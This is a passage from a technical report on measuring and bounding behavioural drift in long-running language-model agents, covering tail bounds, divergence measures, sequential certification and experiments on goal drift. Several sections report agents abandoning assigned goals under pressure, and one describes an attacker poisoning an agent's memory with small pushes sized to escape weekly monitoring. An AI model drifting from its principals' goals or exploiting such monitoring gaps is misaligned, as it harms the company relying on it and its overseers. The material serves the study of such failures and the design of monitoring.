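| The standard deviation is also 0.03 | At most 5.9% | At most 5,900 |
| The distribution is also a bell curve (theorem's bound) | At most 0.034% | At most 34 |
| The same, calculated exactly | 0.003% | 3.2 |

A guarantee about the mean therefore gives almost no protection against a large excursion. Most of the apparent protection comes from assuming a bell curve, which is also the hardest assumption to check. Bhardwaj's 12-turn sessions with a contract contain 1,440 turns in total, and the expected number of exceedances in them is 0.05 at the rate in the last row.

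The shape of the distribution matters even in a simple case. If 100 orders are open and each has a 0.1 probability of being bad, independently of the others, the share of bad orders has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The chance that more than 22 are bad is 0.011%, over three times what a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give. If one misread email can make twenty orders bad at once, the tail is heavier still.

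### How many exceedances to expect

Even if the bell curve is right, a 0.003% chance per step isn't negligible over a long run. Over 100,000 independent steps, the agent would exceed the limit about three times on average, and the chance of exceeding it at least once is 96%.

Steps are rarely independent, because bad orders that reviewers miss one week are still open the next. With correlation, the expected number of steps above the limit is still 3.2, but those steps cluster. The next table assumes the agent has already settled, and its last column is approximate.

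| Correlation between neighbouring steps | Separate excursions expected | Average length in steps | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 96% |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 4.2 | 30% |
| 0.9999 | 0.08 | 42 | 0.5% |

The row for 0.8 is close to what the company would see in weekly snapshots, and about 1,900 agents would produce 100,000 of those in a year. The last row corresponds to measuring one agent's deviation every five minutes for most of a year. Nearly all such years have no exceedance, but a year that has one is likely to have hundreds of five-minute steps above the limit. The company therefore can't judge a run's risk well from the number of steps unless it also knows how strongly the steps are correlated.

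### The time to the first exit

The average time before the agent first leaves the band is another measure of the risk. *Long- and short-time asymptotics of the first-passage time* (2018) notes that the full distribution of this time has no closed formula except in special cases. The mean time is easier to compute, and is given below for a purchasing agent that starts at its mean of 0.10.

| Limit | Standard deviations above the mean | Average time to first exit |
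|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.7 | 30 weeks |
| 0.16 | 2 | 1 year |
| 0.19 | 3 | 8 years |
| 0.22 | 4 | 190 years |
| 0.25 | 5 | 13,000 years |

The average time to exit grows so fast because it is roughly proportional to exp(γη²/σ²), which has the same exponent as the tail bound. Berglund proves a more general result for systems with small noise, in which the exponent is the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. Reducing the noise has the same effect as widening the band. If the company halved σ, a limit of 0.16 would be four standard deviations away, and the average time to exit would rise from one year to 190 years.

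Berglund divides time into long blocks. The system usually returns close to its resting point, so it has about the same small chance p of leaving the band in each block, and the average wait is about 1/p blocks. The chance of staying inside for m blocks is about (1 − p)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows. In an endless run, the agent is therefore certain to leave any band narrower than the range the noise can reach. Guaranteeing that it stays inside requires either a cap on the noise or an end date.

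The chance of an agent exceeding 0.22 is nearly constant over time, at about 0.5% a year, so the first century isn't safe even though the average time to exit is 190 years. A company with 1,000 such agents should expect about five of them to exceed 0.22 each year. Copies of the same model tend to fail together, so there might be several quiet years and then a week in which dozens of agents exceed it. Weekly snapshots would miss roughly three quarters of the exits, because most peaks this high end within days.

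A large excursion may also come with little warning. When noise is weak, the process stays near its mean for as long as possible and then escapes in one large fluctuation, according to *Accelerated first-passage dynamics in a non-Markovian feedback Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process* (2025). Berglund shows that the most likely path out is the usual return path in reverse. For the purchasing agent, correction takes about seven weeks to reduce the deviation from 0.22 to 0.13, so the most likely climb from 0.13 to 0.22 also takes about seven weeks. Years of good records before the climb would be of little help in predicting when it might happen.

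All of this assumes the company tracks a single number. Kersting, Orvieto and colleagues (2022), in *Mean first exit times of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes in high-dimensional spaces*, prove that as the number of dimensions grows, the pull eventually makes no difference to the average time to leave a ball of fixed radius. Noise in many directions adds up and carries the process out before the pull has time to act. If the company tracks 16 independent quantities, each with a standard deviation of 0.03, their typical combined distance from the mean is 0.03 × √16 = 0.12. A single quantity exceeds that margin only 0.003% of the time. A company that adds quantities to its deviation measure may therefore need to widen the band.

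### Excursions that do not return

In the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the pull toward the mean grows in proportion to the distance from it, so every excursion ends. An agent whose errors cause further errors may instead have a limited region of attraction, and an excursion large enough to leave that region would be permanent.

A model fitted inside the band can greatly overestimate the time to escape, as the earlier example x′ = −x + x³ + d shows. At d = 0.3, the system settles near 0.34 and escapes if something pushes it past about 0.79. With random noise of σ = 0.1, an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process fitted to the small movements around 0.34 gives an expected time of about 390,000 units to first reach 0.79. A standard small-noise approximation for the full system gives an average escape time of about 1,300, because the pull back toward 0.34 weakens as the system nears the threshold. At d = 0.2,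 the same approximation gives about 70 million. A modest rise in the steady disturbance can therefore turn an escape that would practically never happen into one that the company should plan for.

A recovery window helps with excursions that return, since reviewers can shorten them. After an escape, the company needs a way to stop the agent and restore an earlier state, because the agent's normal corrections are weaker than the errors they are meant to remove.

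### When correction or noise changes

The theorem treats α, γ and σ as constants. If the purchasing agent's correction rate fell from 0.2 to 0.1, its mean would double to 0.20 and its standard deviation would rise to 0.042. The agent would then be above the 0.22 limit about 32% of the time instead of 0.003%. An agent that spends long, equal periods at rates of 0.1 and 0.3 still has an average rate of 0.2, but it is above the limit about 16% of the time. *The OU² process* (2024) reports a related effect in simulations, where the average time to reach distant levels can fall significantly when the strength of the pull fluctuates at random.

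*Accelerated first-passage dynamics* finds that a process whose motion depends partly on the average of its own history reaches a given level sooner than the ordinary process, which lacks this feedback. An agent that treats its old orders as precedents might likewise leave its allowed range sooner.

Noise could grow as the context fills up. If σ rose by half, the average deviation would stay at 0.10, but the chance of exceeding 0.22 would rise about 120-fold, to 0.4%. A company that monitored only the average would miss this increase.

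Disturbances that an attacker chooses are a different problem because the attacker can time them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent finds in a routine search can corrupt its long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. Random noise seldom causes a large excursion because that takes many pushes in the same direction, which an attacker can supply. An extra 0.024 of bad orders a week would raise the purchasing agent's residual level from 0.10 to 0.22. A push of that size is only 1.3 standard deviations of the ordinary weekly noise, so it wouldn't look suspicious in any single week.

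A probability estimated from past noise doesn't cover such an attacker. The company would need to cap the harm any one source can do, for example by limiting the value of orders a single supplier's messages can trigger before a person reviews them. It could then go back to a worst-case bound.

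## Estimating a drift bound from records of agent runs

So far we have assumed that the purchasing agent's correction rate, new error and noise are known. A real company has only records of what its agent did, and must use them to estimate where the deviation settles and how often it goes far above that level. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments estimates the three parameters of the drift theorem from data. Dongre and colleagues did fit a recursion to measured deviations, and their results show how such a fit can go wrong.

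### Choosing the measure and the reference

The simplest measure counts broken rules. In their experiments, Bhardwaj and colleagues used ordinary code to check order totals, refund rules and transaction limits, so the score did not depend on a model's judgment. But such a count misses anything that no rule covers.

A distance between action distributions can catch more. It compares how often the agent and a reference policy take each kind of action. *Agent Drift* lists several versions that need only logs, including comparisons of how often an agent calls each tool, in what order, and with what values. But the mix of actions also changes when the work changes. If December brings many urgent orders, a well-behaved purchasing agent will take a different mix of actions than it did in October.

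A language model can grade the agent's work on matters of judgement, but this judge may change too. Scores may fall because the judge's provider updated it, even if the agent is behaving exactly as before. *Who Drifted* (2026) therefore uses anchor items to monitor the judge separately from the system it grades.

The reference can be a stronger model, a session in which the agent behaved well, or a record of human actions. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) compares a robot's actions with those of a human operator, starting both from identical situations. If the situations differed, the distance between the actions would partly reflect that difference.

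With language models, the usual way to match situations is to give the agent and the reference model the same history. This can hide earlier mistakes. Suppose the purchasing agent has already agreed to an overpriced contract. A reference model given this history may also pay the invoice, so the deviation at that step is small.

### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Suppose the company sorts the agent's responses to purchase requests into three kinds.

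| Action | Reference P | Agent Q | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the order | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Request another quote | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Refer the request to a person | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is

D_KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/P(x)),

where the sum runs over the actions. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Here only the first action contributes, and the result is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.6), or 0.16 bits.

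The order of the two distributions matters. D_KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite because the reference sometimes passes a request to a person and the agent never does. *Spectral Dynamics of Semantic Drift in Clinical Multi-Agent Language Model Networks* (2026) avoids infinite values by replacing very small probabilities in the denominator with 10⁻¹⁰. That floor would give 2.86 bits for the purchasing agent, but a floor of 10⁻⁵ would give 1.20 bits, so the result depends heavily on the choice of floor, which is arbitrary.

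Dongre and colleagues put the tested model first, which penalises it for doing things the reference would rarely do. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) puts human language first, which penalises a model for no longer producing what people would write. A company worried that its agent has stopped referring requests to people should put the reference first, as the second paper does.

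The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average M:

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M).

It is the same in both directions, always finite, and at most 1 when the logarithms have base 2. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer it for these reasons and apply it to a sliding window of recent actions. Its value for the purchasing agent is 0.053.

A short window produces a positive divergence even when the agent hasn't drifted. Suppose the reference takes 20 kinds of action equally often. An agent that behaves identically will have an average divergence of about 0.09 over a window of 50 actions, and 0.007 over 500. The company needs to know this noise floor before it sets an alarm. *Recursive Governance* (2026) estimates it by repeatedly resampling records of normal behaviour. In its simulation, a badly calibrated threshold of 0.126 instead of 0.052 hid much of one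 agent's drift.

Text also has a noise floor. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts to two small models at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness. The number of distinct answers was still about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Nicholson also warns that measures of word overlap count a harmless paraphrase as a change and may miss a change in meaning. For example, changing an order from 10 boxes to 100 changes only one word.

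Small divergences at each step can also add up to a large one over a run. The KL divergence between two policies over a run is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, each conditioned on the history so far. At 0.01 bits per step, it reaches 20 bits after 2,000 steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that a trained agent's individual actions were still plausible under the model it was trained from. The paper therefore also compares the two models' probabilities for complete runs.

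### From weekly records to a level and a tail

If the company's buyers have time to grade only 20 of the purchasing agent's 100 open orders each week, they should choose those 20 at random. Grading the ones that look suspicious would make the estimated deviation too high.

The next step is to leave out the settling phase. For an agent that starts at a deviation of 0.5, the average deviation is 0.138 over the first 52 weeks but 0.103 from week 13 to week 52, which is much closer to the residual level of 0.10. The company should fix the cutoff in advance, for example at the settling time in its specification. If it waits to choose the cutoff until the curve looks flat, it may pick the quietest part of the record.

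The average of the remaining 40 weeks estimates the level. With a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring weeks, this average is about as precise as the average of five independent values. If the deviation has a standard deviation of 0.03, the 95% margin on the estimated level is also about 0.03. Averaging over ten independent runs would reduce it to about 0.008.

The tail is harder to estimate because grading errors look like excursions. If exactly 10 of the 100 open orders are bad every week, a random sample of 20 will include at least four bad ones in 11% of weeks. The agent would then appear to leave its 0.15 band regularly, although its deviation never changes. The company can grade every order for a few weeks to measure how much of the variation comes from sampling.

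A 40-week record also contains almost no information about excursions that happen once in a thousand weeks, so any estimate of their frequency would depend mostly on the assumed distribution.

### The regression in *Drift No More?*

Dongre and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns. Each version had to have exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone, and 100 to 200 words. Each new turn added an instruction that conflicted with these requirements, such as making the text more conversational or adding a personal anecdote. In the reminder condition, the researchers restated the requirements at turns 3 and 6.

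The other task came from τ-bench, which simulates conversations between customers and an agent for a shop or an airline. The models under test played the customer and had to stick to the customer's goal and personality. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average KL divergence by 6% to 12% for the three models and raised a judge model's score by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

To explain why deviation might level off, the paper proposes

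Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ,

where g is the systematic change, ηₜ is noise of at most ε, and δₜ is the effect of a reminder. The researchers tested this by fitting the change in deviation as a + bD, as described earlier, and read a negative slope b as a restoring force that shrinks large deviations. R² is the share of the variation in the changes that the fitted line accounts for.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Fitted level | R² |
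|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | −1.049 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.007 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | −1.432 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.444 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

All six slopes are negative, and the paper reports that they stayed negative when the researchers resampled the conversations. It concludes that deviation settles at a finite level and that reminders lower this level.

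Some of the measurements are open to doubt. GPT-4.1 is also the reference model, so its rows compare it with itself. This self-divergence is below 0.05 according to the text, but the fitted level without reminders is 1.8. For LLaMA-3.1-8B without reminders, the average divergence is 5.8 in one table and 0.42 in another.

### Other explanations for the negative slopes

Independent noise produces a slope of −1. Suppose the deviation D at each turn is drawn independently around a mean of 15. The expected change by the next turn is then 15 − D, which is −5 when D is 20 and +3 when D is 12. This is a line with slope −1 and a fitted level of 15. Independent noise also gives an R² of about one half in a long record. Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of −1, and the six values of R² average 0.53.

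If each turn's deviation is an independent draw around a fixed level, deviation is still bounded, so this doesn't support the claim that deviation always grows. But in that case we can't interpret the slope as a correction rate, or tell from the data what would happen after a serious mistake that stays in the context.

Short records add a second problem, because even a random walk, which has no restoring force, usually gives a negative slope. For example, suppose a deviation goes up or down by 1 at each turn with equal probability, and the record contains two changes. The slope is 0 if both changes go the same way and −2 if they go opposite ways, so the average is −1.

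The fits in the paper seem to use seven turn-to-turn changes each. Eight turns have seven changes between them, and all six reported rank correlations are values that seven points can give. Over all coin-flip walks with seven changes, the average slope is −0.57, and 23% of the walks have a slope at least as steep as the −0.957 for GPT-4.1. A longer record would reduce this negative bias, but measurement noise would still push the slope towards −1.

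The slope of −2.444 makes the linear model unstable. The model multiplies the distance from the fitted level by 1 + b at each turn, so it is stable only if b is between −2 and 0. Here the multiplier is −1.444, so a value one unit above the level would be 1.4 units below it at the next turn, then 2.1 above, and 13 below after seven turns. The fitted level of 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders is therefore a point that the linear model moves away from, and the fall from 20.4 to 17.6 is weak evidence that reminders lowered a resting level. The reminders came at only two of the turns, so a model with constant coefficients may have been the wrong one to fit.

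LLaMA-3.1-70B's fitted level also contradicts the paper's claim of a consistent downward shift, since it rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. The τ-bench averages are better evidence that reminders help, because they don't depend on the regression.

The theoretical bound has an error as well. The paper states it as

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ),

where D* is the resting level, λ is a number between 0 and 1, and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. If δ̄ is greater than ε, the last term is negative. With λ = 0.8, ε = 0.02, δ̄ = 0.03 and a starting distance of 0.4, the right-hand side is −0.007 after ten steps, but a distance can't be negative. The mistake is to treat a reminder as something that always brings the deviation closer to D*. In a linear model, a steady push of δ̄ moves the resting level itself down by δ̄/(1 − λ), and the noise around the new level is still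 as large as ε/(1 − λ). Stronger reminders would lower the centre of the band without making it narrower.

An experiment can test for correction more directly by varying the starting deviation. The company could start one group of agents at a deviation of 0 and another at 0.5, and give both the same kind of work. In the simplest model, the average gap between the groups is multiplied by 1 − γ each week, so with γ = 0.2 it would fall to 0.054 after ten weeks. If the deviation is a random walk, the gap stays at 0.5, and if it is independent noise, the gap disappears after one week. New error cancels out if it is the same in both groups. The bad orders planted in the second group should resemble the agents' own mistakes, because obvious ones would make correction look faster than it is.

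### Steady growth and failure without return

Two other models could produce a record that looks fine for a while. In one, the deviation grows by a small amount at every step. A specification should include the smallest growth rate a test could have detected, because a trend of 0.001 a week is hard to see in three months of noisy data but adds about 0.05 in a year.

In the other, an agent works well until it makes a mistake from which it never recovers. Averages over many runs can make this look like correction. Suppose agents start with a deviation of 0.05, but each week 2% of those still at 0.05 jump to 0.60 and stay there. The average deviation after t weeks is 0.60 − 0.55 × 0.98ᵗ. An agent with a correction rate of 0.02 and a residual level of 0.60 would have the same curve, although none of these agents corrects anything. The company has to look at individual runs to tell the difference.

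Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple version of failure without return. Ord used results from METR, a research organisation that measures how well agents do on tasks that take people different amounts of time. The model has a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, is always the same. With a half-life h, the success rate on tasks of length t is

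S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes and an 80% rate on tasks of 15 minutes. The model predicts 19 minutes for the 80% rate, which is within the uncertainty of METR's estimate. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

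Ord withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), in which the hazard falls over time if k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A falling hazard would be favorable for long episodes, because an agent that had survived the start would be less likely to fail later.

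However, Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates by task length can't show that the hazard falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks gives the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing each hour on half the tasks and a 50% chance on the other half. In the combined data, 30% of attempts fail in the first hour, 24% of the remaining ones in the second and 19% in the third. The hazard is constant within every task, but it seems to fall because attempts at hard tasks tend to fail earlier. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

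Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two effects. If each task has a constant hazard, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run of length 2t succeeds. Zhao applied a more general version of this test to METR's data and found that several of the strongest models appeared to have a hazard that rises during a task. This interpretation assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one.

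Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic and found that it fails. The open model Qwen3-8B got 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. A second model showed a larger gap. Most of Qwen3-8B's drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. Although these were not agent tasks, they show that the total length of a task can change how an agent performs at the start.

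The company should therefore record whether each run is inside its band at fixed checkpoints, as well as whether the task succeeds at the end. It should also compare the same opening weeks in short and long episodes. To look for runs that leave the band and don't return, it can borrow a method from *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which estimates the chance of a final event separately at each step. A run that ends without the event provides evidence only about the steps it completed. For the purchasing agent, the event would be an excursion that lasts longer than the recovery window.

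### What a clean record permits one to say

Suppose the company runs its agent n times in a simulator and never sees a violation of a hard constraint. If the true violation rate per run is p, the probability of seeing no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After 200 clean runs, the upper bound is 1.5%. Bhardwaj and colleagues give 1.8% for the same count because they use a two-sided interval.

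To show that at least 99% of runs are free of violations, the company needs 299 clean runs, and for 99.9% it needs 2,995. Under the bell curve in the previous section, the chance of a deviation above 0.22 was 0.003%. Checking that figure without assuming a bell curve would take about 100,000 independent observations, all at or below 0.22.

Testing is expensive even for less ambitious claims. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) calculates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run, one check costs $25,000 to $75,000. Besides pass and fail, the paper allows a verdict of "inconclusive" when there are too few runs to decide.

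A sequential test requires fewer sessions because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the company wants to know whether its agent complies in 95% of sessions or only 85%. The score starts at 1. Each compliant session multiplies it by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and each failed session multiplies it by 0.05/0.15, or one third. The agent passes when the score reaches 20, which limits the chance of a false pass to 5%. An agent with no failures passes after 27 sessions, and each failure adds about ten more compliant sessions to the number required.

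Bhardwaj and colleagues put the average at roughly 58 sessions, compared with 184 for a test of fixed size. Part of this difference comes from the choice of comparison, because 184 is the number of sessions needed to estimate any success rate to within ten points. A fixed-size test designed to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 95%, with a 5% chance of each kind of error, would need about 90.

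### Certificates that allow constant checking

A fixed-size test is valid only if the company chooses the number of sessions beforehand. If people check a dashboard every day and stop when the result looks good, a bad agent has many chances to pass by luck.

The solution is to treat the score as money in a series of bets. Write y for the outcome of a session, 1 if the agent complies and 0 if it fails, and p₀ for the success rate that the company wants to rule out. Before each session, the company bets on compliance, and afterwards it multiplies its money by

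1 + λ(y − p₀),

where λ sets the size of the bet. If the chance of compliance never exceeds p₀, whatever happened before, these bets can't make money on average. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then says that the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however long the company watches and whenever it decides to stop. With p₀ = 0.85 and λ = 0.784, the multipliers are the same 1.12 and one third as before.

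Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 500 missions for each of 8,000 agents whose success rate was exactly at the limit. Across the six bet sizes they tried, at most 4.71% of the agents ever received a false certificate. A badly chosen bet size makes a good agent take longer to earn a certificate but doesn't make false certificates more common.

The words "whatever happened before" matter because the outcome of one session can depend on the outcomes of others. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides whether every session this year succeeds or every session fails. Each session has a 50% chance of success, but once the first has succeeded, the rest are certain to. The agent would then earn a certificate from a test against a 50% success rate in half of all years. For the purchasing agent, the coin might be a price list that is either right or wrong all year. One good year certifies performance only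 under that year's conditions, and the company needs runs under other conditions to make a broader claim.

A certificate of this kind also never expires by itself. In one check, Bhardwaj and colleagues gave an already certified agent 340 failures in a row, and the certificate stayed in force, as designed. It shows only that the evidence was once strong enough, so the company needs a separate alarm to detect whether the agent has since got worse.

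*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats such an alarm as change-point detection, in which a more sensitive alarm detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, a common test that compares recent scores with earlier ones raised a false alarm in 75% of drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A betting test raised one in about 3% and still detected most real changes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) also addresses changes that nobody thought to measure, by learning from past data how to bet on the next change.

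### When copies fail together

All the counts of runs above assume that runs fail largely independently of each other. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a related assumption with pairs of agents that worked in sequence on 6,000 retail and financial missions. Both agents used Mistral Small 24B. The first failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of these, which is the 90% overlap mentioned earlier.

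Agents that worked in parallel and never saw each other's output also failed together far more often than expected by chance, so the handoff from the first agent to the second can't be the only reason for joint failures. In one such arrangement, two copies of the same model both failed on 83% to 85% of the missions where at least one failed.

Using a different model for the second agent helped a little. The second agent succeeded on 8% of the missions the first had failed when both used the same model, and on 13% when it used a model from another company. As long as the two models were different, whether they came from the same company made no consistent difference. The replacement models also differed in ability, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of different blind spots from the effect of different skill.

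For a company testing its purchasing agent, running many copies through one simulated year is therefore a poor substitute for simulating many different years, because every copy receives the same misleading email and confusing price list. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured correlations between 0.58 and 0.92 for the failures of paired agents. If every pair among 100 copies had a correlation in that range, the 100 runs would be worth between one and two independent runs for estimating the failure rate. Running each copy through a separately generated year, with its own suppliers, prices and emails, would bring the equivalent number of independent runs much closer to 100.

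## What experiments on long episodes have found

Over a long run, an agent's deviation can settle, keep growing, or jump to a level it never returns from. Experiments with real language models have shown signs of all three, mostly in runs of fewer than a hundred steps. The outcome often depends on what is already in the agent's context, so a test that always starts with a clean context can miss a lot.

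### Holding to a goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund, with one trading quarter per step. The instructions set a goal, such as maximising profit. The agent then received emails and news articles with arguments for a competing goal, such as cutting the portfolio companies' emissions, but no direct instruction to switch. Each stock served only one of the two goals, so the researchers could tell which goal the agent was following from its purchases alone.

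The researchers call their score goal drift, although it measures deviation. It is the share of the budget that the agent invests in the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it invests in them under pressure. If these shares are 90% and 60%, the score is 0.3.

One experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs of 30 steps each. When the prompt only stated the goal, the models' final scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for maximising profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for minimising emissions. The agents deviated little when the prompt told them to pursue their goal and ignore the other.

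These scores can't show a quick recovery, because they accumulate over the run. With equal budgets each quarter, an agent that bought only the wrong stocks for ten quarters and only the right ones for the next twenty would still score 0.33. Once an agent had bought the wrong stocks, the simulation also began sending it articles that praised the new strategy, so the disturbance grew with the deviation, much like the purchasing agent's bad precedents.

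In a second experiment, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. The first phase lasted up to 64 steps, and the researchers measured deviation over the next ten steps. The longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Deviation rose with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini already deviated substantially after a first phase of 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no deviation in any of 240 runs.

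Agents did worse at selling the wrong stocks than at buying the right ones. After some long first phases, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks but kept many of the wrong ones. In the recursion, this corresponds to a small new error and a low correction rate.

This also makes the effect of length harder to interpret. Suppose budgets and prices stay constant, and an agent buys only the right stocks after the switch but never sells anything. Ten quarters later, the wrong stocks make up 62% of its portfolio if the first phase lasted 16 quarters, and 86% if it lasted 64. The longer phase gives a higher score even though the agent behaves identically after the switch.

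To find out what caused the deviation, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same. Deviation was much lower in almost every case. When they replaced the agent's own messages with random text, deviation rose with the number of such messages. Agents therefore seem to copy the pattern of their earlier responses, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. The researchers advise against using the test to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for the best model tested.

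### Taking over a bad record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the fund simulation with newer models and a score based on the current portfolio, so an agent that recovered could return to a score of zero. Under pressure to abandon the profit goal, every newer model stayed at or very near zero for 30 steps, but GPT-4o mini did not.

The newer models then took over for ten steps after a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had deviated. This resembles the test for correction described in the previous section. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the deviation. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it.

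Ten steps are too few to tell slow recovery from none, since 60% of the initial gap would remain at a correction rate of 0.05 per step. But slow recovery doesn't explain a deviation that grows after the takeover. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved more like systems outside their region of attraction, and nothing in their clean 30-step records indicated this. All the takeovers in this test used the same GPT-4o mini run, so the test doesn't show how often a bad record would have this effect.

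Recovery was harder in the version with a temporary goal. After a 32-step first phase and ten more steps by GPT-4o mini, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero within ten steps. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old holdings. Clearer instructions sometimes helped. In the pressure test, GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

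An agent's own record can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the original instructions to name the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. If a company changes its purchasing policy while the agent's context is full of orders placed under the old one, editing the agent's instructions may therefore not be enough.

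In another simulation, agents had to order an emergency-room queue by insurance status while messages urged them to order it by medical need. The deviation was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini in the pressure test, only Qwen3-235B still deviated notably. Menon and colleagues suggest the others deviated little because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. It may also be that patients leave the queue whether or not the agent corrects its mistakes, whereas stocks stay in the portfolio until the agent sells them. A company's open orders also disappear once the supplier delivers, but by then the company may have paid for them.

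### Errors that lead to more errors

In the model with self-reinforcing errors, new error grows with existing error at a rate κ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues found this effect in a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). At each turn, a language model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added the number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

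To separate the effect of errors from that of a long context, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The larger this share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just old mistakes carried forward. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in those histories still made them less accurate.

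Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For the other models, removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect, while asking them to check their answers did not eliminate it.

Later work shows that reasoning does not always help. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with incorrect solutions and told them to check those solutions first. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 59% to 21%, of Qwen3-32B from 50% to 37%, and of GPT-5 from 91% to 85%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their performance.

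The two results are probably compatible. Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models saw earlier totals and could work out each new one afresh, whereas Cheng and colleagues showed models a complete wrong argument about the problem they had to solve. A purchasing agent may therefore be safer seeing a list of its past orders than its own long, mistaken argument for choosing a supplier. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, but improved with a majority vote over independent attempts.

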